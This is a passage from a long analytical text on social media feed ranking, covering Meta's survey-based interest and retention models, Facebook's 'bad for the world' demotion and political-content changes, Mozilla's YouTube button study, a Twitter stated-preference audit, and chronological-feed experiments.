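Meta has published much fuller results for a different question about Reels, its short videos. Every day it chooses some viewing sessions at random and asks users to rate, from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" According to Meta's 2026 engineering post, the company weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, as TikTok does, and then divides them into matches and non-matches.

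Meta added a small layer to its existing model, which predicts responses such as likes, shares and watch time. The new layer combines these predictions with other information about the user and the video, and learns which combinations indicate a good match. For instance, a long predicted watch time might be a strong sign of interest for one kind of video and a weak sign for another. Meta can train the layer on relatively few survey answers because the main model has already learned from a very large record of behavior.

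Meta compared the layer with the rule of thumb it had been using to infer people's interests:

| | Old rule | New layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of actual matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Of every 100 videos the old rule identified as matching people's interests, users confirmed the match for 48. The new layer raises this to 63, so more than a third of its positive predictions are still wrong.

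Meta uses the new score at two stages of ranking. Early on, the score helps decide which videos to consider, which matters because the value function can only promote videos that have become candidates. Near the end, the score enters the value function, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest.

In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.84 percent. If the first figure is a relative change, 400 high ratings per 1,000 answers, for example, would become about 422. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and retention improved.

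These are good results, but they do not show that Meta would keep a survey signal that reduced retention, because the company reports that every use it deployed had improved its most important retention measures. The 2020 dispute over downstream MSI is better evidence of how Facebook treated a proposal that might harm its main metric.

The question is also about interest, which is different from value. Someone who finds it hard to stop watching videos of road accidents could truthfully say that another one matches their interests "a great deal". In the terms of the potato-chip model, the survey may identify material that engages the reflective self for longer, or material that each user most likes to watch on impulse. Either would explain the increase in engagement. To find out which had happened, Meta would need to ask users a different question, ideally some time after the session.

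### Asking users whether they will come back

Another group at Meta surveyed people about retention directly. Immediately after a recommended video, Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", a measure they call "retentive relevance". Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected 63,708 answers to this question in 18 countries, along with 58,872 to the interest question and 76,263 to a version of the "worth your time" question.

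They then tried to predict whether each user would watch videos again the next day. A model that knew only the user's past behavior, the content and some demographic details was right 78.0 percent of the time. The researchers added the answers to one survey at a time:

| Information added | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
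| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Part of its advantage may come from asking people to forecast the same outcome that the model is meant to predict. A person who has decided to delete the app will probably answer "very unlikely" even after a good video.

The finding about "worth your time" is more important for judging what companies will do, because a team with a retention target has little reason to give those answers much weight if they don't help predict whether a viewer will return tomorrow. For motivation, learning and do-it-yourself videos, viewers' stated intention to return had an average correlation of 0.69 with "worth your time". The correlation fell to 0.51 for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, where the intention to return followed interest more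 closely.

But ranking by "worth your time" might still improve retention. The interest question was no better at predicting next-day visits, yet ranking by predicted interest raised retention in Meta's Reels test. One answer about one video may add little to a detailed record of someone's habits, even though changing every video in the feed makes a difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms had at least one item-level survey whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, while predictions from other surveys did not. They knew of no clear public evidence for this.

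Bakhshi and colleagues went on to use predicted answers to their new question in a live ranking. They changed a video's score only when the model was fairly sure:

- If the predicted probability of an intention to return was above 0.76, the video received a fixed bonus.
- If it was below 0.38, the video lost points in proportion to how far below it was.
- Between these limits, the score stayed the same.

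With this rule, a video at 0.18 loses twice as much as one at 0.28, and a video at 0.50 loses nothing. In a 14-day test, reports of unwanted content fell by 1.36 percent and "not interested" clicks by 2.6 percent. Sessions per user rose by 0.030 percent, or about 3 extra sessions in 10,000, but the margin of error was almost as large as the gain. According to the paper, neither the next-day predictions nor the two-week test can establish long-term value to users.

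A longer test of direct feedback was under way several years earlier. In WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, Stray and Hadfield (2023) announced that they had been working for two years with Meta employees, researchers from several universities, and nonprofit groups on an experimental change to Facebook's feed. The ranking would respond to volunteers' feedback over several months. This could have addressed the main gap in the evidence, because the people running the test did not all work for Meta and it was long enough for habits to change. The group does not appear to have published any results as of December 2026.

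### Buttons for rejecting posts and videos

Platforms can also learn what people dislike without a survey. In September 2021 Facebook finished adding an X to the corner of each post. Clicking it hides the post and makes the software show fewer like it. In his interview with Hendrix, Stray says that people use the X considerably more than other controls because it is visible on every post. They still use it rarely. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as much as positive ones.

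Facebook nevertheless used them to train a model that predicted whether each user would dislike a post. According to the leaked analysis, adding this prediction to the ranking raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3 percent, the measure of whether posts helped people understand political issues by 3.9 percent, and the measure of useful political discussion by 4.3 percent. Inflammatory viral posts became 8 to 10 percent less common. These results are more convincing than an improvement in dislikes alone would be, because Facebook judged the model by measures it wasn't trained on. They suggest that a company can get some of the benefit of a survey from a button that costs much less to run.

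Users who press such buttons may expect the unwanted posts to stop. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested whether this happens on YouTube. They worked for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, the button either sent YouTube one of four genuine signals, such as "dislike" or "not interested", or did nothing, as a control.

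During the study 6,147 volunteers rejected a total of 30,314 videos. The researchers counted a later recommendation as bad if it was similar to a video that the same person had rejected. Research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos by hand, and a language model trained for the purpose estimated the similarity of the rest, for about 163 million pairs in all. Engadget and Tubefilter (2022) report the main results:

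| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Reduction compared with the dummy button |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |

These figures imply a rate of about 39 percent with the dummy button. Even the most effective signal therefore prevented less than half of the unwanted recommendations. The signal whose name best describes what the user wants to say was the least effective.

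Mozilla's *Quantitative study* set a demanding standard. It acknowledges that a single click perhaps should not remove a whole subject from someone's recommendations, and that people may watch similar videos after rejecting one. Someone who dismisses a bad bread recipe may still want good ones. The volunteers also cared enough about their recommendations to install an extension. But the random assignment makes the comparison between buttons reliable for this group, and in a separate survey of 2,757 participants, many said YouTube's controls had changed nothing.

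A later academic audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), found that the controls had little effect on the recommendations that appear while a video is playing. Of the 300 American adult YouTube users it surveyed, 44 percent did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Those who knew of it rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, a more favorable assessment than Mozilla's.

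## Facebook's "good for the world" surveys and the ranking of political posts

Facebook's "worth your time" surveys asked about a person's own experience. In 2020 the company also asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained a model on the answers. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes what happened when engineers tested the model, drawing partly on a summary from the company's internal network.

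### Two versions of one demotion

The survey alarmed some employees because users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. An internal analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that this pattern was strongest among the top 1 or 2 percent of posts by reach. Ranking helps determine reach, so Facebook seemed to be giving some of its largest audiences to posts that users considered bad for the world.

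The team then trained a model to estimate the probability that a user would rate a post as bad for the world, which employees called P(Bad for the World). In the first test, Facebook demoted posts that scored high, and people saw fewer objectionable posts. They also opened Facebook less often, which lowered sessions, a measure executives watched closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote, explaining why it tried something else.

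In the second test, Facebook demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. A greater number of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall. The company approved this version.

The formulas are not public, but an invented example shows how a rule can affect more posts and achieve less. Suppose the strong rule takes 60 percent off the score of any post with a predicted probability above 0.8, and the weak rule takes 20 percent off any post above 0.5:

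| | P(bad for the world) | Original score | Strong rule | Weak rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election rumor | 0.85 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Heated argument | 0.60 | 7 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Family photo | 0.10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recipe | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rumor drops from first place to last under the strong rule, which changes one score, but stays first under the weak rule, which changes two.

### A question about other people

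Someone can enjoy a cruel joke about a politician, find it worth their time, and still think such jokes make public life worse. Asking whether a post is "good for the world" can therefore reveal harm that clicks, retention and "worth your time" all miss, since the people harmed may never see the post. But a company is less likely to profit from using the answers, because a reader who loses an enjoyable but harmful post has less reason to visit, while the benefit goes mostly to others.

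Users also have to guess at effects they cannot observe, and on political subjects many may call the other side's posts bad. If the software ranked posts by each person's predicted answer, it could hide conservative posts from liberals and liberal posts from conservatives. Averaging the answers of everyone surveyed would avoid this, but would give the larger political group more say.

Checking a new survey against an established measure is ordinary practice. So even if Facebook chose the question because it matched other measures of misinformation, as former employees claim, that does not by itself discredit the question. If users had rated known hoaxes as good for the world, the question would have been a poor guide to harm. An internal document from 2020 also openly described the purpose as supporting models that would demote unwanted material.

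A company creates a problem when it cites the survey answers as independent evidence of what users want. If a team tries 20 wordings and keeps the one that best matches its misinformation scores, the match no longer shows that users share the company's judgment, because the team selected for it. Cunningham writes that platforms prefer to justify such decisions by appealing to user preference or retention, because they attract criticism when they openly judge political content. Choosing the question this way seems legitimate if the company discloses how it chose and what it meant to demote. Without that disclosure, users may think their answers determine what gets demoted, when the company has already decided.

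### What a ban on engagement losses rules out

The team behaved as if Facebook had a rule against losing sessions, though the company may never have written one down. Such a rule is stricter than giving engagement a heavy weight. Suppose one change cuts views of harmful posts by 20 percent and sessions by 0.2 percent, while another cuts harmful views by 5 percent and leaves sessions alone. A company that weighs the two goals would have to decide whether the additional 15-point reduction in harmful views is worth losing 0.2 percent of sessions. Under a rule against any loss, it would choose the second change even if the first removed every harmful post.

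Whether a change passes the rule also depends on the size of the test. A small experiment may fail to detect a real loss, so several changes that each cause a small loss could pass while one larger and more useful change failed. The finding that the weaker demotion "did not reduce" sessions means only that the team detected no reduction.

Facebook disputed that it decides such questions based on engagement. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told the Times that the company never makes a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2021), Facebook said that its evaluation of employees does not depend on any single goal or metric. Both statements could be true of a company that considers many goals but treats a fall in sessions as enough reason to reject a change.

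Politics may have been an obstacle as well as engagement. Facebook had a model that demoted "hate bait", posts that provoke floods of hateful comments, but applied it only to groups, not pages. Two people told the Times that the policy team had feared the model would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, denied that politics or lost usage had been the reason. He said the model could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could abuse it by flooding a page with toxic comments.

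### The holdout that reversed after two years

In The Information, the entrepreneur Roddy Lindsay urged Facebook to accept a short-term loss to use ranking trained on surveys. The Minimum Integrity Holdout, a group of users whose ranking included fewer quality terms, offers some evidence on whether the loss would have been short-term. After a month, these users were still more active than others by most measures. After two years, they were less active overall, according to Jeff Horwitz's 2023 book *Broken Code*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite.

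A launch rule that forbade any loss would therefore probably have blocked the quality terms, even after a month-long test. The delay may occur because people keep clicking misleading headlines for some time before they decide the feed is not worth opening.

The stronger "bad for the world" demotion would not necessarily have had the same benefit. Removing the terms for clickbait and "adsfarm" pages had the largest effects in the holdout, and clickbait disappoints the person who clicks on it. Cunningham distinguishes such low-quality material from "sensitive" material, such as partisan or hateful speech, which often attracts users and keeps them coming back. A post that readers enjoy but consider bad for the world may belong with the sensitive material. If so, the sessions lost by demoting it might never return. A short test cannot distinguish a temporary loss from a permanent one, because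 sessions or views may fall at first in both cases.

### A temporary boost for trusted publishers

Days after the November 2020 election, employees told Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were going viral. Facebook assigned publishers a secret "news ecosystem quality" (N.E.Q.) score, based on signals about the quality of their journalism, which normally played a minor role in ranking. The employees proposed giving it more weight. Zuckerberg agreed, and posts from CNN, NPR and The New York Times became more visible, while posts from partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

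Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said the company had never planned to make the emergency measures permanent, and Facebook reversed the boost in December, as a Times story reprinted in the Deccan Herald reports. Osborne said the boost was meant to limit inaccurate claims about the election. Some employees have said in internal documents and interviews that Facebook withdrew its emergency safeguards for the sake of growth.

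Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimate the combined effect of these measures in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Using Meta's data on views of more than a thousand news sources, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent between election day and early March 2021. Facebook made 63 emergency changes to the feed in this period, so the figure does not measure the effect of the N.E.Q. boost alone. The reduction also continued for months after Facebook ended the boost, which suggests that other changes, or a different supply of news, contributed to it.

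The advocacy group Media Matters found that right-leaning pages kept their usual level of engagement in the 20 days after the election. This is consistent with the estimate, since many right-leaning pages are not untrustworthy news outlets, and engagement is not the same as views.

A feed with fewer untrustworthy sources may still have had little effect on people's attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment that cut volunteers' exposure to such sources by about 70 percent over several months and had no measurable effect on their attitudes. The average user already saw little of this material, and a small minority saw most of it. An experiment on individual volunteers also cannot show how publishers would change their work if Facebook rewarded quality permanently.

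Facebook kept some signals of news quality. In January 2021 it began giving less distribution to articles without original reporting or analysis, according to *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* (Brown and Levin, 2020), a company post that was later updated. In December it dropped another signal, whether a publisher was open about who wrote its articles, because it had made no significant difference.

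### Less politics, then more

Three weeks after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, Zuckerberg told investors that people did not want "politics and fighting" to take over their experience. In February Facebook began reducing political content for a small share of users in four countries and surveying them about it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (2021), the company reported "positive results" in August, extended the test to four more countries, and said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

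The change went further than the announcement suggested. According to a later Wall Street Journal report, based on internal documents and quoted by Techdirt, Facebook had entirely stopped using predicted comments or shares to promote political posts. Employees considered this "defensible" because it did not require the company to judge viewpoints. The change also resembled the earlier proposal to reduce downstream MSI, which Zuckerberg had been unwilling to extend to all topics if it harmed engagement.

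This time usage fell and Facebook kept the change. Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The company could therefore accept lower usage when it expected enough relief from political or reputational pressure in return. Two other platforms at the 2024 industry workshop also used modified ranking for civic and health posts.

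At first, Facebook also favored political posts that users considered worth their time over posts that merely riled them up, according to the opening of the Journal's report, reproduced by the Election Law Blog. In late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board chose a blunter approach and told employees to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Several things then went wrong:

- Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less.
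- Complaints about misinformation rose.
- Donations through Facebook's charity fundraisers fell in the first half of 2022.
- The share of American users who thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics stayed at about 60 percent.

An internal presentation had warned that the remedy did not match the complaint. Most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, but they disliked the divisiveness and misinformation within it. Zuckerberg's phrase "politics and fighting" had combined two things that users judged differently, and a survey that does the same cannot show which one to remove.

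By the summer of 2022 Meta had switched to a milder version. The Washington Times (2023) quotes a July 2022 statement in which the company said it had put less emphasis on shares and comments for political content worldwide. According to the Journal's figures in Social Media Today, politics fell from 6 percent of feed views around the 2020 election to less than 3 percent. In April 2023 Meta also stopped showing several political posts in a row.

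The best outside measurement, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025), covers news rather than politics as such. It examines 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations. A typical post drew about 2,400 reactions between April 2020 and March 2021 and about 520 between June 2023 and April 2024, a fall of 78 percent. Over the same period, the news organizations did not post less, and reactions rose on 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Netflix and Walmart. A change in ranking is therefore the most likely cause. But reactions could have fallen further than views, because they are a form of engagement and Facebook had stopped favoring posts likely to start arguments.

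Talaga and colleagues also found that low-quality outlets lost the most, whereas the Journal reported larger losses for high-quality publishers. The two accounts use different definitions of quality and different measures, and the Journal's account covers a harsher policy that Meta soon softened.

Meta reversed course in January 2025. Zuckerberg said people wanted to see civic content again and that Meta would phase it back into Facebook, Instagram and Threads (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2025). Meta also announced that it would replace fact-checkers with user-written notes in the United States. It had also cited users' wishes when it reduced political content, but its own researchers had found by 2022 that most users did not want less of it. Opinion may have changed in the four years between the two decisions, but the announcement also came two months after the election of Donald Trump, who,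 like other leading conservatives, had long accused Facebook of bias against them.

Reactions to news then nearly doubled, from about 630 per post to 1,190, but only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. Talaga and colleagues estimate that the increase began around December 9, 2024, a month before the announcement, though their margin of error includes the announcement date. The change of president may also have raised interest in news. Their data end on February 13, 2025, so they don't show whether the recovery lasted into 2026 or whether Meta again promotes political posts based on the comments and shares it expects them to receive.

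## A test of ranking Twitter by what users said they wanted

Most of the evidence on survey-based ranking comes from the companies that use it, but Milli and colleagues audited Twitter from outside the company. In February 2023 they had 806 American users rate tweets from their own feeds, then used the ratings to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. They published the results in PNAS Nexus in 2025.

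### How the audit worked

Participants installed a browser extension that copied the top ten tweets from their engagement-based feed and hid the page while it worked. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed shows what people get by choosing whom to follow, so if the engagement feed is angrier, the difference comes from Twitter's selection and not from the user's taste for angry accounts.

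Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. They judged how angry, anxious, happy or sad each author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right and said whether it was hostile toward the opposing side and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, answering yes, no or indifferent. Some people took part up to four times, so the study covers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

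To simulate a feed ranked by stated preference, the researchers gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for a no. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty that the person had rated, and broke ties at random. The table shows how the engagement feed and the simulated feed each differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| | Engagement feed | Stated-preference feed |
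|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Out-group animosity (hostility toward the opposing side) | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Readers' feelings toward their political opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Stated preference, all tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 |
| Stated preference, political tweets | −0.18 | +0.79 |

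Overall, participants wanted 65 percent of the tweets in the engagement feed, compared with 63 percent in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, they rejected 22 percent from the engagement feed and 16 percent from the chronological one. Tweet authors expressed anger in 62 percent of the engagement feed's political tweets, compared with 52 percent of the chronological feed's. Readers reported feeling both happier and angrier with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. The researchers had expected the engagement feed to make readers happier but less angry, since Twitter tests its ranking for retention.

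The simulated feed's large gain in stated preference is almost automatic, because the same answers were used to select the tweets and to grade them. The other rows are more informative. Ranking by stated preference produced a much calmer feed than ranking by engagement, but a slightly angrier one than date order. One likely reason is that about half of the candidate tweets came from the engagement feed.

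### Fewer tweets from the other side

The simulated feed was less partisan than the engagement feed mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 34 percent of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33 percent in the simulated one. Readers did not feel significantly better about their opponents under the simulated feed than under the engagement feed.

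In left-leaning participants' feeds, right-leaning tweets made up 16 percent of political tweets under Twitter's engagement ranking, but only 8 percent in date order. For right-leaning participants, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21 percent in both. Seeing fewer tweets from the other side is not necessarily harmful, since people who mostly see their opponents at their angriest may think worse of them. But a feed that keeps attacks on those opponents and removes their replies is unlikely to reduce political hostility.

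Milli and colleagues therefore tried a variant that took half a point off any hostile tweet. A hostile tweet the reader wanted scores 0.5, below a civil one they wanted (1) but above any tweet they were indifferent to (0), so the penalty only breaks ties. Suppose a user wants 12 of 18 tweets, and 3 of those 12 are hostile. Showing the user ten of the 12 at random would include 2.5 hostile tweets on average, while the variant would show all nine civil tweets and only one hostile one.

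This small change cut attacks on the reader's opponents to 17 percent of political tweets. Overall animosity was 0.25 standard deviations lower than in the chronological feed, and stated preference did not fall. The result depends partly on the coarse scale, because a yes could mean that the reader loved a tweet or mildly liked it. The variant may therefore have replaced some favorites with tweets the reader cared about less. A seven-point scale would leave fewer ties to break, and reducing hostility might then visibly lower stated preference. Bridging is another possible remedy.

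### The opposite result on Facebook

A study of Facebook found that ranking by users' stated preferences would show them more from people in other groups. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that people favor their own group more when they act quickly than when they stop to think. Software trained on quick reactions would then learn a stronger bias than its users would endorse.

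They first tested this in the laboratory by having 981 people choose movies recommended by strangers, whose names suggested their race and gender. People in a hurry favored recommendations from their own group by 3.1 percentage points, and people with plenty of time by 1.4. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favoritism at either speed, so the laboratory evidence about people's own choices is mixed.

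The researchers then interviewed 662 American Facebook users by video. Of the first 60 items in their feeds, participants rated the posts that came from people, on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely wanted to see). Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. For 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places.

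For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts that each person had reacted to or commented on:

| | Share from the user's own race |
|---|---|
| Ten posts the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| First ten posts Facebook showed | 50.5% |
| Last ten posts the user interacted with | 59.9% |

Ranking by stated preference would have shown these users more posts from people of other races, but on Twitter it showed users fewer tweets from political opponents.

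Milli and colleagues suggest that people favor their own political side partly by choice. Someone who notices that they skip posts by Black friends may regret it, but a committed Democrat may see no reason to stop skipping Republican posts.

The two studies also define groups differently. Agan and colleagues classified posts by who wrote them, whatever the subject, and most Facebook users presumably find little to object to in a friend's wedding photo. The Twitter study classified tweets by their political content, and many came from strangers. A user may reject such a tweet because of its content rather than its author.

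Some Facebook users may also have given answers they thought an interviewer would approve of. The researchers did not tell users that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 they asked had guessed. The researchers also argue that a wish to appear unprejudiced should have affected the ratings for "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, where they detected no bias in the ranking. But for that list they asked how familiar each person was, and a factual question gives users less opportunity to change their answers to look good.

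People's different attitudes toward the two kinds of favoritism seem the most plausible explanation, though the difference in content probably contributes. Either way, asking people what they want can correct a bias only if they reject it on reflection. This limit applies to a correction proposed by Agan and colleagues, in which a platform would use a small sample of ratings to learn which kinds of posts people engage with more or less than they say they want to, then adjust the ranking of similar posts. The correction should move posts from other racial groups up on Facebook, but it might move political opponents' tweets further down on Twitter.

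### From a simulated feed to a real one

Nobody used the stated-preference feed, so the audit cannot show how it would have affected engagement or retention. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed than with the chronological one, but the stated-preference feed might have done better or worse than either.

If Twitter used this ranking, it would have much less information about each user than the study did. The study paid participants $10 for about half an hour's work and required them to rate every tweet. Twitter would have to rely mostly on predicted answers, and if these were as inaccurate as the predictions reported at the 2024 industry workshop, the gain in wanted tweets would be far smaller. But Twitter could choose from far more than twenty candidate tweets, which might include civil tweets from political opponents that users would welcome.

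The audit also covers only two weeks, and those weeks were unusual. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. More than three-quarters of participants leaned left. Because it is a snapshot, the audit can't show how people would change their tweets to suit a new ranking, as publishers adapted their posts after Facebook's 2018 change.

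Rating tweets one at a time may contribute to the loss of opposing views, because no single rating can express a wish for variety. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young adults to put together a whole news feed for an imaginary user. Participants prioritized accuracy and diversity, and found the results more satisfying than a feed designed to maximize engagement. The sample was small and excluded people whose behavior already matched their stated preferences.

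Two other studies also examined whole feeds rather than single posts. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 percent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, and 29 percent preferred the baseline feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users choose which values their feeds should promote and found the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

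### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Before the audit, Milli had worked at Twitter on a way to rank by value without surveys. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one explicit signal, which they called an anchor, to estimate how other behavior relates to value. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. They applied the method to notifications about tweets that Twitter's software had selected, not to the main feed.

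If people press the button only on notifications they do not value, then a behavior that seldom goes with a press is probably a sign of value. In simplified form,

P(valued | behavior) = 1 − (press rate with that behavior) / (press rate for unwanted notifications)

If users press the button on 2 percent of all unwanted notifications and on 2.1 percent of the notifications they click, the formula gives a −5 percent probability that a clicked notification was wanted, which is impossible. This can happen because people often click on a notification to see what it is before they reject it.

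The researchers solved this with a Bayesian network, a diagram that specifies which behaviors depend on which others. In effect, it compares clicked notifications only with unwanted notifications that users also clicked. If users press the button on 2.1 percent of all clicked notifications and 6 percent of the unwanted ones they click, a clicked notification has a 1 − 2.1/6 = 65 percent chance of being valued. If they press it on 0.4 percent of the notifications they click and then reply to, the chance for those is 1 − 0.4/6 = 93 percent. These press rates are invented, but the 65 and 93 percent match the model's actual estimates. To estimate how often people click on unwanted notifications, the researchers used notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that nobody valued them.

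The model also accounted for combinations of behaviors. A long session on Twitter implied a 91 percent chance that the user valued the notification if they had opened it from the phone's home screen, but 64 percent if they had clicked it inside the app, since someone already using Twitter might have stayed for other reasons. The usual weighted sum, with one fixed weight per behavior, would give the long session the same weight in both cases.

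The method depends heavily on the anchor. Milli, Belli and Hardt mention an angry reply as an example of engagement without value, yet their model treats replies as strong evidence of value. A user who is drawn into an argument and later regrets it may never press "See less often", and the model will then count the argument as something the user valued. The researchers chose not to judge their measure by its effect on engagement because they expected value and engagement to differ. They suggested checking it against users' survey answers, but the paper doesn't report such a check or whether Twitter went on to choose notifications using the measure.

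## Chronological feeds: experiments and legal requirements

Surveys and anchors help platforms predict more accurately what a user values, whereas a chronological feed doesn't use such predictions. Academics have tested chronological feeds in two large experiments, and legislators in the European Union, New York and California have passed laws that push platforms toward them.

### What date order removes and what it leaves

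Sorting a feed by date removes predictions of whether a post is clickbait or worth the user's time, as well as predictions of likes and comments. It also removes any demotion that works by lowering a post's score, and usually removes recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The platform still deletes posts that break its rules, and the user still sees whatever the followed accounts publish.

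A chronological feed rewards accounts that post often. Suppose someone follows 30 friends who each post once a day and 4 news outlets that each post 30 times a day. The outlets supply 120 of the 150 daily posts, so if they read the newest 50 posts, about 40 will be from outlets. If one outlet doubles its output, its share of the feed rises from 20 to 33 percent, even if nobody likes its posts any better.

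Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured the difference on X in 2023 by recording the first 100 posts that volunteers would see in each of its two feeds:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organizations | 27% | 11% |
| Posts from political activists | 22% | 27% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42% | 52% |
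| Political posts | 47% | 50% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

The algorithm also affects which accounts people follow, because they find many of them through recommendations. People may therefore have followed some of the accounts in Milli and colleagues' chronological baseline because of what Twitter had shown them.

### What it cost in company tests

Facebook tested a chronological feed in 2018. After ten days, time on the site was down 3 percent and still falling, according to company results that Cunningham has collected. Twitter kept a holdout group on a chronological feed for much longer, and people in it saw about 38 percent fewer posts.

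The two figures measure different things over different periods, so they do not show that chronological order hurt Twitter more. Part of either loss may have come from the lack of recommended posts rather than the order. A feed limited to followed accounts runs out of new posts when the user reaches those from the last visit, while a feed that adds strangers' posts can go on indefinitely.

The two figures also don't show that users were worse off, since a shorter session can be a better one in the potato-chip model. The companies clearly lose, though, because fewer impressions leave fewer places for advertisements.

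### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta on consenting American users, 23,391 on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. From late September to late December 2020, a random share of the users on each platform saw posts in chronological order, while the rest kept the usual ranking. The researchers combined surveys with Meta's records of what participants saw and did.

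The participants were unusually heavy users. On Facebook, those with the usual ranking spent 73 percent more time per day than the average American user, and those with date order spent 37 percent more. Date order therefore reduced time on Facebook by about a fifth. On Instagram, the two groups spent 107 and 84 percent more time than average, so date order reduced time there by about a ninth.

In relative terms, political content in the feeds rose by about 15 percent on Facebook and 5 percent on Instagram. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by about 69 percent on Facebook and 22 percent on Instagram, but remained a small part of the feed. On Facebook, uncivil content fell by nearly half, and people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

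So the algorithm had been promoting incivility on Facebook but also limiting the reach of untrustworthy sources. Removing a whole ranking system also removes its useful parts. Facebook's Minimum Integrity Holdout is a cleaner test of those parts because it removed only the predictions of quality.

Showing posts in date order had no detectable effect on participants' political knowledge, issue polarization, or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other.

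Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook's emergency election measures had altered the comparison. Those measures suppressed untrustworthy news during part of the study, so participants who kept the algorithm saw less of it than usual. That would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison. Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook ran in those months, and had not claimed that the result would hold for every version of the algorithm.

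The objection applies most strongly to the finding on untrustworthy sources, which may well exaggerate the usual difference. It applies less to the finding on incivility, because if the emergency measures also reduced uncivil posts in the algorithmic feed, the usual gap would be even wider than the one the study found. Attitudes did not change even when a later experiment directly reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, so the result on attitudes would probably have been the same if the algorithmic feed had carried somewhat more content from those sources.

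### Switching X's algorithm on and off

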